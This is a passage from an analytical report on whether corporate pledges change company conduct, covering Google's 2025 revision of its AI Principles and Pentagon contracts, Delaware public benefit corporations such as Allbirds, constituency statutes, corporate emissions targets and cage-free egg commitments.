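| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will "stay consistent with" those principles |
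| Other harm | Where there is a material risk, only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |

Google explained the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published their own standards since 2018. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win, and wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. The announcement does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance", so a reader who didn't know the old text would not have learned from it what Google had removed.

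Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) reports that he later said "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the laboratory, replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just helped remove two prohibitions from them. The new text still weighs benefits against risks and refers to human rights, so Hassabis is partly right. But the old list ruled out some work whatever its benefits, while the new text leaves each case to Google's judgment. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that nobody can violate a principle that only commits them to decide case by case.

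The change also affected older promises about DeepMind. According to Turner, Hassabis has said that when Google bought the company in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

No public campaign was asking Google to remove the exclusions. Google's explanation and the contracts that followed suggest the company wanted to be free to compete for government work.

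### Military work in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google and three other AI companies. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Google's announcement at the time mentioned efficiency and innovation.

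Google still turned some work down. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Turner, one of the company's harshest critics, accepts this as a sign that Google's ethics review sometimes affects its decisions.

On 27 April, Google amended its 2025 contract with the Pentagon to allow the use of its Gemini models for classified work. A spokesperson confirmed the change to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The amendment permits "any lawful government purpose", and Android Authority reported that it gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models (*Google is back in the defense business*, 2026).

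The contract also has a clause on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, describes the clause as banning use of the models for either purpose without appropriate human oversight and control. Turner notes that the clause uses only the words "should not" and considers it unenforceable. Even if read as a ban, the clause is narrower than the 2018 exclusions, because it would allow an autonomous weapon with appropriate oversight.

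Hours before news broke of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Google responded in a statement to the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

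Turner had helped collect about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had personally signed the 2018 weapons pledge. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they decided. Turner left in June. Dean left by early August, though Turner knows of no public evidence that Dean left because of the contract. Turner's account is first-hand but one-sided, and he did not see the negotiations with the Pentagon.

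More people resigned over the military contracts. A director left in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). The research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Liguori told the BBC that she had lost confidence in the company's loyalty to its stated values. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI Principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns.

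### Why the protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In 2018, Google had little to lose by giving way to the protesters. By 2026, the government had become a more demanding customer. When Anthropic, another AI company, refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to other businesses. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted classified work, so a refusal by Google would not have kept advanced AI out of the Pentagon. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

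Protest had also become riskier for staff. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after a sit-in against Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Liguori said colleagues feared retaliation. After the 2025 revision, employees could no longer cite a published rule against weapons work.

Even so, the 2018 retreat had a lasting effect on Google's reputation. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times article in which people familiar with the negotiations said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. Some Trump administration officials also feared that it might back out again. Giving up the contract was a costly signal that gave customers information about Google that the motto alone had not.

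### Why one company cannot give a rate

Google employees organised around the words of its pledge, and managers could cite the more specific 2018 text when they declined a contract. But a company can rewrite a specific promise once it gets in the way, as Google did. It made the change openly, in a document that journalists and staff could compare with the old one. Without the earlier text, Google's move into weapons work would have been harder to notice.

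Nobody can use these decisions to calculate the share of promises Google kept. They are on the list because they caused a public fight, and most projects that managers quietly drop on ethical grounds leave no public trace. The scoring is also arbitrary, since Maven counts as a failure if the test is whether Google took the work and as a success if the test is whether it stopped. With seven decisions, rescoring Maven alone would change the rate by 14 percentage points. The decisions aren't independent either, because the Maven protest led to the AI Principles and still affected negotiations eight years later.

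There is also no otherwise identical company without the motto to compare Google with. Microsoft is perhaps the nearest comparison. It kept its search engine Bing in China under the censorship rules after Google left in 2010, and in 2019 it kept a contract to supply headsets to the US Army despite a staff protest. That contrast weakly supports the view that the motto mattered, but Google's founders also had far more voting power than Microsoft's managers, and Microsoft had long been a military supplier.

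## Benefit corporations and other laws that put purpose beside profit

Google dropped its ban on weapons work by publishing a new web page. A benefit corporation can't change its purpose so easily, because the purpose is in its charter and changing the charter takes a shareholder vote. Its directors also have a legal duty to weigh that purpose against profit. A general pledge should therefore be most likely to change conduct at a benefit corporation, but researchers have learned far more about the charters and funding of these companies than about how they treat people.

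Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. By the end of 2023, 42 states and the District of Columbia had one (Dammann 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). Delaware's 2013 law matters most, because most large American companies are incorporated there. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti 2026) counted more than 6,000 public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023, though some well-known companies, including OpenAI, have since adopted the form.

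### What a Delaware PBC must do

A PBC's charter must say that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The wording can be very broad. Coursera, an online education company, describes its mission as reducing barriers to world-class education for everyone. Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, names the ethical treatment of animals and an open supply chain.

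The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Suppose a shoe company could switch to a cleaner glue that costs an extra $2 million a year. The board of an ordinary Delaware company can approve the switch if it believes shareholders will gain in the long run, perhaps because customers will like the shoes better. A PBC's board can approve it even if it expects the switch to leave shareholders poorer.

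It can also reject the glue. The law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, a problem the Business Roundtable raised in 1997 when it called balancing unworkable. In practice, the duty to balance mostly gives managers permission to weigh other interests as they choose. Chen and Mezzanotti note that practitioners generally read the law as giving managers more flexibility, and that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company.

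A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. It doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, unless its charter requires it.

### Who can sue, and how a company leaves

Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance. If a PBC names a city's economic development as its benefit and then does nothing for the city, neither the city nor the company's employees or customers can sue.

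Shareholders who want to sue must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. At a company worth $10 billion, $2 million is only 0.02% of the shares, so a fairly small fund could bring a case. Winning would be much harder, because a court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Neglecting the public benefit also often costs shareholders nothing, so they may have no loss to claim damages for.

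A company can drop PBC status if its board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Delaware at first required 90% of shares to approve a conversion into a PBC. It lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020.

If a PBC gave up a lot of profit for its purpose, Dammann argues, an outside investor could buy control cheaply, convert the company back into an ordinary corporation, stop the spending and sell at a gain. The people who were supposed to benefit would have no vote. The more profit a PBC sacrifices, the more attractive it becomes to such a buyer.

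PBC status is easy to confuse with two other arrangements, which the table sets beside it.

| | Delaware PBC | Certified B Corp | Company under a stakeholder statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Legal form | Private label | Ordinary company in a state with such a law |
| What it requires | Directors must balance three interests | The company must meet B Lab's standards | Nothing; directors may consider other groups |
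| Who can act on a failure | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million in shares | B Lab, by withdrawing the label | In general, nobody on behalf of those groups |
| How it ends | Board proposal and shareholder vote | The company lets the certification lapse | The company moves to another state or the law changes |

### Missing reports

Many states go further than Delaware and require benefit corporations to publish an annual report that assesses them against a standard set by an outside body. Outsiders can check this duty more easily than the others. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, J. Haskell Murray (2015) found that fewer than 10% of early benefit corporations complied. Neither Verheyden (2018) nor Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), who examined 1,530 firms, found that reporting had become the norm.

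Low compliance doesn't prove that these companies neglected their purposes. Many were tiny, and some owners may not have known about the reporting rule. A bakery can skip its report and still give its unsold bread to a shelter. But without the reports, the public couldn't tell whether companies were pursuing their purposes, and the laws' designers had relied on publicity for much of the enforcement. Most states impose little or no penalty for a missing report, though in Minnesota a company that fails to file loses its benefit corporation status.

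Researchers can't repeat these studies on most Delaware PBCs, because an outsider can't tell whether a company sent its report only to shareholders or never wrote one. The best-known PBCs are therefore subject to weaker disclosure rules than small benefit corporations in many other states.

### Certified B Corps

A Certified B Corp has passed an assessment by B Lab, a nonprofit that also lobbied states to pass benefit corporation laws. For most of the label's history, a company needed at least 80 points out of 200 on a questionnaire about its workers, customers, community, environment and governance. B Lab checked the answers and reassessed the company every three years. In 2025 it replaced the points total with minimum requirements in each of several areas, so a company can no longer make up for poor treatment of its workers with a good environmental score.

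B Lab also asks companies to adopt a legal form that protects stakeholders, where one is available, and a company may give up its certification rather than do so. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 as a Certified B Corp. It would have had to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified. In 2017, under a new chief executive and pressure from investors, it gave up its certification instead.

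Certification is more informative than a company's own statement because an outsider makes the assessment. But as Dammann points out, it covers only the company's record up to the date of the assessment. That may be enough for a shopper choosing a carton of eggs, but an employee deciding whether to spend ten years at the company also needs some indication of how it will behave in the future.

There is little evidence on whether certification changes conduct. *A Configural Framework of Practice Change for B Corporations* (Sharma, Beveridge and Haigh, 2018) describes companies that changed their practices around certification, though not all in the same way. That makes a commitment effect plausible. For example, a manager filling in the questionnaire may notice that the company has no parental leave policy and write one. But companies choose to apply, usually because they expect to pass, and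 a study of applicants can't show what they would have done without applying. Higher scores at reassessment wouldn't prove that conduct had changed either, because companies also get better at filling in the form.

The most careful statistical work concerns growth. Parker, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth*, found that certification slowed companies' growth in the short term, especially at smaller and younger ones. If so, certification is costly, but it is a credible signal of sincerity only if it costs insincere companies more. That is likely if they have to change more to pass, though the slowdown alone doesn't show it.

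### What listed PBCs put in their charters

A PBC's founders can make the status harder to remove than Delaware law does. They can require a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes, for any amendment that would end the status or change the named benefit. Dammann looked for such clauses in the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. Laureate Education was the first to list, in February 2017.

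Only four of the 19 charters had such a clause. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to draft this protection.

Dammann matched 17 of the PBCs with 20 ordinary Delaware companies each, similar in size and listed for the same number of years. (The other two PBCs had no financial data yet.) The PBCs' charters contained nothing to help shareholders enforce the public benefit, such as an offer to repay the legal costs of those who sue. All 17 PBCs protected their directors from liability, as did the ordinary companies. The PBCs also shielded their boards from shareholder pressure about as much as the matched companies did, averaging 5.06 on Dammann's index of six protective clauses, against 5.00.

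Nine of the 19 PBCs had dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, as at Google. Such shares can protect a purpose, but only while their holders believe in it. They are also common at companies that make no pledge, because founders like to keep control. Dammann reports that PBCs used them somewhat more often than the matched companies, though the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison deserves little weight because the table behind it gives rates of 94% for PBCs and 81% for the matched companies, and 94% is inconsistent with nine out of 19.

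Twelve of the 19 had B Lab certification, either directly or through their operating subsidiaries. Dammann counts certification, supermajority clauses and dual-class shares as meaningful signals of commitment, finds that 16 of the 19 sent at least one, and takes this as reassurance that companies do not use the form merely for greenwashing. That seems generous, because of the three, only a supermajority clause binds a company to its purpose after its controlling shareholders lose interest, and 15 of the 19 companies had none.

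Dammann attributes the weak charters to lawyers' inexperience. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one listed PBC, and PBCs with more experienced advisers were more likely to have protective clauses. On this view, charters will improve as lawyers learn, and legislators should wait before tightening the rules. But founders who care more about the purpose may also seek out lawyers who know the field, which would produce the same pattern. Inexperience with PBCs also does not explain well why lawyers left one clause off a list of clauses that already needed a supermajority.

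The study has little evidence on conduct itself. PBCs had essentially the same Refinitiv ESG scores as the matched companies. Roundtable signatories, who had made a looser promise, scored higher than other companies on Refinitiv's ratings. With so few PBCs, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, and the scores depend partly on how much a company discloses.

PBCs also paid lower dividends relative to their assets and carried less debt. Dammann suggests that they might be saving money for their social aims, but acknowledges that this is conjecture. A simpler explanation for the lower dividends could be losses, since the PBCs' average return on assets was −17% and companies losing money on that scale rarely pay dividends.

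### Why investors' money is not evidence of conduct

Chen and Mezzanotti tested whether investors avoid companies whose directors may put something else ahead of profit, as founders used to fear. Among startups that incorporated in Delaware between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of public benefit corporations had raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of other startups.

The doubling that Chen and Mezzanotti report in their abstract overstates the advantage, because some startups raise money as ordinary companies and become PBCs later. Nearly 80% of conversions at venture-backed companies took place in the same quarter as the first venture investment or after it, so many of these companies were not yet PBCs when they attracted investors. The table shows the results when Chen and Mezzanotti leave them out.

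| Comparison | PBCs' lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raw rates within three years, converted companies included | 5.6 |
| Without converted companies, same year of incorporation | 2.9 |
| The same, with industry and home state also held constant | 2.7 |
| Without converted companies, ignoring deals that involved impact investors | 2.1 |
| Without converted companies, any venture capital by the end of 2024 | 3.6 |

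A lead of 2.9 points is still about half of the average rate, and the margin of error is about one point, so the form doesn't seem to deter investors. The timing of conversions supports this. Roughly 12% took place in the quarter of the first investment, about twice the rate of any other nearby quarter, and venture investors can usually veto a change of legal form.

Chen and Mezzanotti think the main reason is that some investors want to back companies with a social purpose. Venture firms were 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year after they had raised a fund with social aims. Some states restricted public pension funds, which supply much of the money in venture capital, from considering anything but financial returns. Among startups seeking private capital in those states, the share incorporating as PBCs then fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of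 1.4% across the sample.

An investment is evidence of what the investor believed at the time, or wanted its own clients to see, but not of whether the company later paid its suppliers on time or polluted less. Chen and Mezzanotti also found that venture investments in PBCs were more likely to end in a stock market listing, but a listing measures success for investors. They consider it an open question whether PBCs deliver on their purposes.

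The funding results give some reason for caution about treating PBC status as a sign of sincere purpose. In the earlier example of sincere and insincere firms, a larger benefit from signing drew in firms that did not mean it. Easier access to capital is a large benefit, and PBC status costs little to adopt. The drop in new PBCs after the pension fund restrictions suggests that many founders choose the form with investors in mind. It doesn't show that those founders were insincere, because some may have kept their purpose without the label.

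In one result that bears on conduct, PBCs were more likely than other startups to file patents on environmental technology, though no more likely to file patents overall. This is consistent with PBCs doing different work, but it looks more like a selection effect than a commitment effect. A founder who sets out to build better batteries will file such patents under any legal form and may also be more inclined to choose the PBC form.

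### Allbirds

Allbirds made wool sneakers and sold them as the environmentally responsible choice. It began as an ordinary company in 2015 and, according to Chen and Mezzanotti's registration data, became a PBC the following year. Its charter listed environmental conservation as its public benefit. It raised $78 million in venture capital before going public in 2021, and its market value peaked at more than $4 billion.

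The shoe business then lost money for years. Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 the company had closed all its full-price stores in the United States, and that it agreed to sell the brand and the footwear business for $39 million, about 1% of the company's peak value. The buyer was an affiliate of the brand management company American Exchange Group. The sale left the company listed on the stock market with almost no business.

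On 15 April 2026 Allbirds announced that it would use $50 million in new financing to rent out computing power for artificial intelligence under the name NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had never sold an AI product and had no expertise in the field. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) reported that the shares closed 582% higher that day and that the company had been days away from closing permanently.

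The company also asked shareholders to end its PBC status. In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), dated 8 May, Allbirds said the computing business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". The sale agreement barred it from competing in footwear. The directors approved the change unanimously and wrote that they had considered the company's new strategy and the effect of PBC status on its "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives". They named no environmental factor, though their list allowed for others they thought relevant.

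Chen and Mezzanotti's results suggest that PBC status may help startups attract venture investors who like a social purpose. But Allbirds was now borrowing through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, to buy graphics processors, and its directors evidently thought the status might hinder this financing. They proposed dropping it, although they could have kept it and proposed a new public benefit that suited a computing company.

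Allbirds had both of the charter protections that Dammann counts. Ending its benefit corporation status required two-thirds of all votes, and the company had dual-class shares, with 6.2 million Class A shares carrying one vote each and 2.5 million Class B shares carrying ten. The Class B holders had 80% of the votes with 29% of the shares, so they could have passed the amendment even if every Class A holder had opposed it.

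In the vote on 3 June, 26,898,660 votes were in favour, 28,038 were against and 8,315 were abstentions, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The votes in favour were 85% of all the votes shareholders could have cast and 99.9% of those cast for or against. Even if each opposing vote came from a single Class A share, the opponents owned about 0.3% of the company, too little to meet either ownership test for a lawsuit over the duty to balance.

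The outcome may have been settled in advance. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary* (2026) records that shareholders with about 71% of the votes had already agreed to support the asset sale "and related proposals". If the charter amendment was one of these, it had the two-thirds it needed before the company mailed the proxy statement. Speculators who bought shares after the AI announcement did not decide the vote, because only people who owned shares on 13 April could take part. Those shareholders had invested in a shoe company with an environmental purpose.

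By 17 June the company had completed the sale, doubled its financing facility to $100 million, named a new chief executive, and taken the name Smartbird instead of the planned NewBird AI (Smartbird, 2026). Its first computing deal was small, a three-year server lease worth about $2.75 million.

Allbirds dropped its environmental clause through the procedure in its charter and told shareholders what it was doing, so it would be unfair to say that it broke its pledge. It had already failed as a shoe company, and keeping the clause would not have saved any jobs. The brand continues under its new owner. The case provides little evidence about whether PBC status affected how Allbirds made shoes in its better years. It does show that the status gave no protection once those who controlled the votes no longer wanted the purpose, which is the situation Dammann worried about. A supermajority clause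 can stop a bare majority from dropping a purpose over the objections of a large minority, but hardly anyone at Allbirds objected.

One company is a small sample, and this one was in an extreme position. In a paper dated the day before the vote, Chen and Mezzanotti found no venture-backed PBC that had converted back to an ordinary company before or around its listing. Investors seem willing to keep the status while it costs them little.

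### Laws that let directors consider other groups

More than 30 states, but not Delaware, have passed a weaker kind of law, often called a constituency statute, which allows the directors of ordinary companies to consider employees, suppliers, communities and other groups. Most did so during the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s, when managers argued that they needed the power to refuse a bid that would hurt workers and towns.

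These laws are useful to researchers because they applied to every company incorporated in the state, whether or not it had asked for them. A difference-in-differences comparison therefore avoids much of the selection effect.

Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) made this comparison in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* and found that companies in states that passed a statute later filed more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. They think employees experiment more when they expect their company to treat them well and tolerate failure. The effect was larger in consumer industries and in industries with poor environmental records, where good relations with outside groups may matter more.

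This is the most encouraging evidence that a law on corporate purpose can change what companies do. However, the statutes also made hostile takeovers harder, and many states passed them along with other anti-takeover laws. Managers who feel safe from a takeover may invest more in research because they can wait longer for results, without caring any more about their employees. Patents are also mainly an asset for shareholders. An increase in patents is consistent with better treatment of employees but doesn't measure it.

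A more recent legal change in Nevada had worse results. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, which found that public companies in Nevada had weaker governance and invested less after the state gave managers more freedom to pursue aims besides shareholder value. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different laws, periods and outcomes. But managers can use extra discretion for their own comfort as well as for employees or research.

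### What leaders asked for when they sold the company

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) examines more than 100 sales of public companies to private equity firms over about two decades, all in states with constituency statutes. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel chose these sales because corporate leaders had both the legal right and the bargaining power to protect stakeholders. Private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so employees and communities had reason to worry. A board negotiating a sale can ask for limits on layoffs or a promise to keep a plant open, just as it asks for a higher price.

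The leaders got shareholders more than the market price, and got themselves payments and often continued jobs. They got very little for anyone else. The few protections for employees or communities were mostly too vague or too short to matter, and the people they were meant to help usually couldn't enforce them.

The same three researchers repeated the analysis in *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), using more than 100 acquisitions worth at least $1 billion each, all made during the pandemic. By then many chief executives had publicly endorsed serving all stakeholders, and the risk to employees was obvious. The results were much the same, and most of the deals did not even include payments for workers who might lose their jobs after the sale.

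One objection to the test is that directors who are about to leave have less reason to worry about their reputation with employees, so they may treat employees better in ordinary years than in a sale. Some directors may also have chosen a gentler buyer, which would not appear in the contract. And a protection that lowers the price reduces what shareholders receive at the moment when they are watching most closely.

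Those objections limit how far the findings extend to daily business. They don't show that the statutes achieved their purpose, which was to let directors protect other groups when selling a company. A PBC's directors have a duty, not just permission, to balance those groups' interests with shareholders', which ought to help in such a negotiation. When Allbirds sold its shoe business, however, one of the staffing terms it agreed to protected the buyer by requiring Allbirds to make reasonable efforts to keep the people needed for the handover for 30 days after closing.

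## Pledges with a number and a date, followed to the deadline

A company that promises to balance everyone's interests can nearly always claim that it did, but a company that promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025 will find it harder to claim success if it hasn't. The Roundtable Statement contains no such targets, but thousands of companies have set them separately, and enough deadlines have now passed to work out how often companies meet their targets.

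### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

The most careful count covers 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, took the targets from CDP, an organisation that surveys companies each year about their climate data. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average promised cut was about 24%.

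By their own reports, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome. For example, when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year but included new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

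The success rate therefore depends on how one counts the silent companies. Some of them had promised to cut their total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output, and for these Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data the companies still disclosed to estimate that about 63% would have missed their targets. The middle row of the table applies that share to all 320 silent companies.

| Treatment of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared | Share of companies that met their target |
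|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 88% |
| 63% of them assumed to have missed | 72% |
| All counted as having missed | 61% |

Some of the companies that stopped reporting on their targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones. As a group, the companies that stopped reporting cut emissions about as much as those that reported success, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic doesn't explain most of these cases, because only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020.

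Even the 61% is probably a little too high. The sample leaves out companies that stopped answering CDP, and a company that met one target and silently dropped another counts as a success. The results are also self-reported, though Jiang and colleagues confirmed that companies reporting failure had cut their emissions less than those reporting success. The count also doesn't show that the targets caused the cuts, since some companies would have made the same cuts without one.

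### What a missed target cost

Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, only three got press coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their target, and all twelve had met it.

Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, trading volume, the tone of news coverage or the number of environmental shareholder proposals. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that the rating firm MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. But companies had received better press and higher ratings after announcing their targets.

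This is close to the earlier example in which insincere firms gain by signing. With the invented benefit of 10 and loss from exposure of 40, a 3 in 88 risk of exposure gives an insincere firm an expected loss of about 1.4, so it signs. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that more companies may have begun to announce targets they didn't intend to meet because they had seen that failure had no consequences.

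The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Over roughly two weeks around the articles, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. The share price drops are very weak evidence, since there are only two and other news could have caused them. But if the press mostly learns of failures from the companies that admit them, a company that fails is better off not disclosing it.

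More scrutiny doesn't always solve this. In countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, fewer companies reported meeting their targets, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suspect that dropping a target is less damaging than missing it when people are watching. But missed and disappearing targets were both rarer in countries with a freer press, and companies whose emissions got more media coverage met their targets more often.

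Outside bodies check many climate targets, but mainly when companies set them. NewClimate Institute, a research organisation, argues that the system rewards companies for setting ambitious targets, with little attention to whether they meet them.

### Cage-free eggs

Food companies' promises to stop using eggs from caged hens have been tracked far more persistently. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal advocacy groups, presses companies to make these promises and then publishes which companies have kept them. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, Sarfas (2025) reported for The Humane League, a campaign group, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. That figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

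More than 1,000 further pledges fell due in 2025, and many companies did not keep them. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, gives February 2026 figures from the tracker Chicken Watch in its review *Tactics In Practice*. Companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges due in 2025 or earlier, compared with 93% of those due by 2024.

The 64% includes the older pledges, so it makes the 2025 result look better than it was. If companies kept 93% of about 1,150 older pledges, they kept about 1,070. Since 64% of roughly 2,150 total pledges is about 1,380, they kept only about 310 of the 1,000 due in 2025. The inputs are rounded and come from two trackers, but the share kept in 2025 must be somewhere near a third.

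It will probably rise, because the February count came within two months of the deadline, while companies with older pledges had had at least a year longer to finish late or report. The pledges due in 2025 may also have been harder to meet, since many were worldwide promises by multinationals.

Campaigners count a pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. They may also ask a supplier or look for an outside audit, but much of the tracking relies on what companies publish. Because they count companies rather than eggs, the rate would overstate progress if the companies that kept their word used fewer eggs than the rest, as a reader of Betts's (2025) post about the figures pointed out. This appears to be a real problem in the United States, where one researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that 75% of hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for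 companies to meet their pledges. The actual share was 46%, up from 6% in 2015.

*As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that among American food manufacturers, Hershey reached 100% cage-free eggs in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025, while Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed the deadline and removed their policies. The article is a press release from the Humane League, which has an interest in showing that its campaigns work and in shaming companies that resist. Its judgments can change quickly. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but a later Humane League campaign page, *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, lists the company among six that are "walking away" from their promises.

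A company that breaks its pledge faces campaigns of this kind, but no fine for the breach itself. In one survey that Faunalytics describe, 46% of a grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. In another, 56% of egg buyers didn't know whether their grocer had made one. Without campaigners, most of those customers would never learn that a company had failed, as the supermarket chain Kroger did. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* publicised that failure.

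### Whether the egg pledges caused the change

Egg producers might have moved hens out of cages even without the pledges, because governments were banning cages over the same years. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012, and ten American states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to separate the two causes with data from 44 countries over 13 years. The paper, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, adjusts for cage laws, deaths from bird flu and lasting differences between countries. Each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, a hundred more pledges in a country would be associated with a rise of 3.5 points (1 to 6).

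This is better evidence of a commitment effect than any study of the Roundtable Statement offers, because it measures what companies promised to change and adjusts for the law. But it is still observational, and campaigners may win pledges most easily where shoppers are already switching to cage-free eggs. The researchers tested for this kind of feedback loop, but a test can't rule out every form of it.

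The result also depends on what companies pledge to change. Many of the same campaigners promote the Better Chicken Commitment, under which companies promise to buy chicken meat only from slower-growing breeds that have more space and better housing and are slaughtered less painfully, with an outside auditor confirming that these standards are met. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the commitments due in 2025 or earlier, and 76% of the companies had published nothing about their progress.

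Faunalytics put the extra cost of production at 6 to 22% for chicken raised to the pledged standard and at 8 to 19% or more for cage-free eggs, so the cost per bird or egg does not obviously explain the gap. But a chain that sells fried chicken presumably spends far more on chicken than on eggs, so a similar percentage increase adds more to its total costs. The chicken pledge also requires five changes rather than one. Companies that have improved space and housing still resist the slower-growing breeds, which are the expensive part. The chicken campaign is about a decade younger, too, which may explain some of the gap.

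When about 20% of American hens were cage-free, Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns, reported an estimate that just under half of companies making new animal welfare pledges would follow through. This early estimate was too low for eggs and much too high for chicken.

### One company, two regions

Some multinationals have kept a cage-free egg pledge in one part of the world but not in another. In November 2026 campaigners named ten companies that had each promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. None had confirmed doing so in Asia, according to *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a copy of the campaigners' press release, which draws on the companies' own reports.

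| Company | Result in the West | Result in Asia |
|---|---|---|
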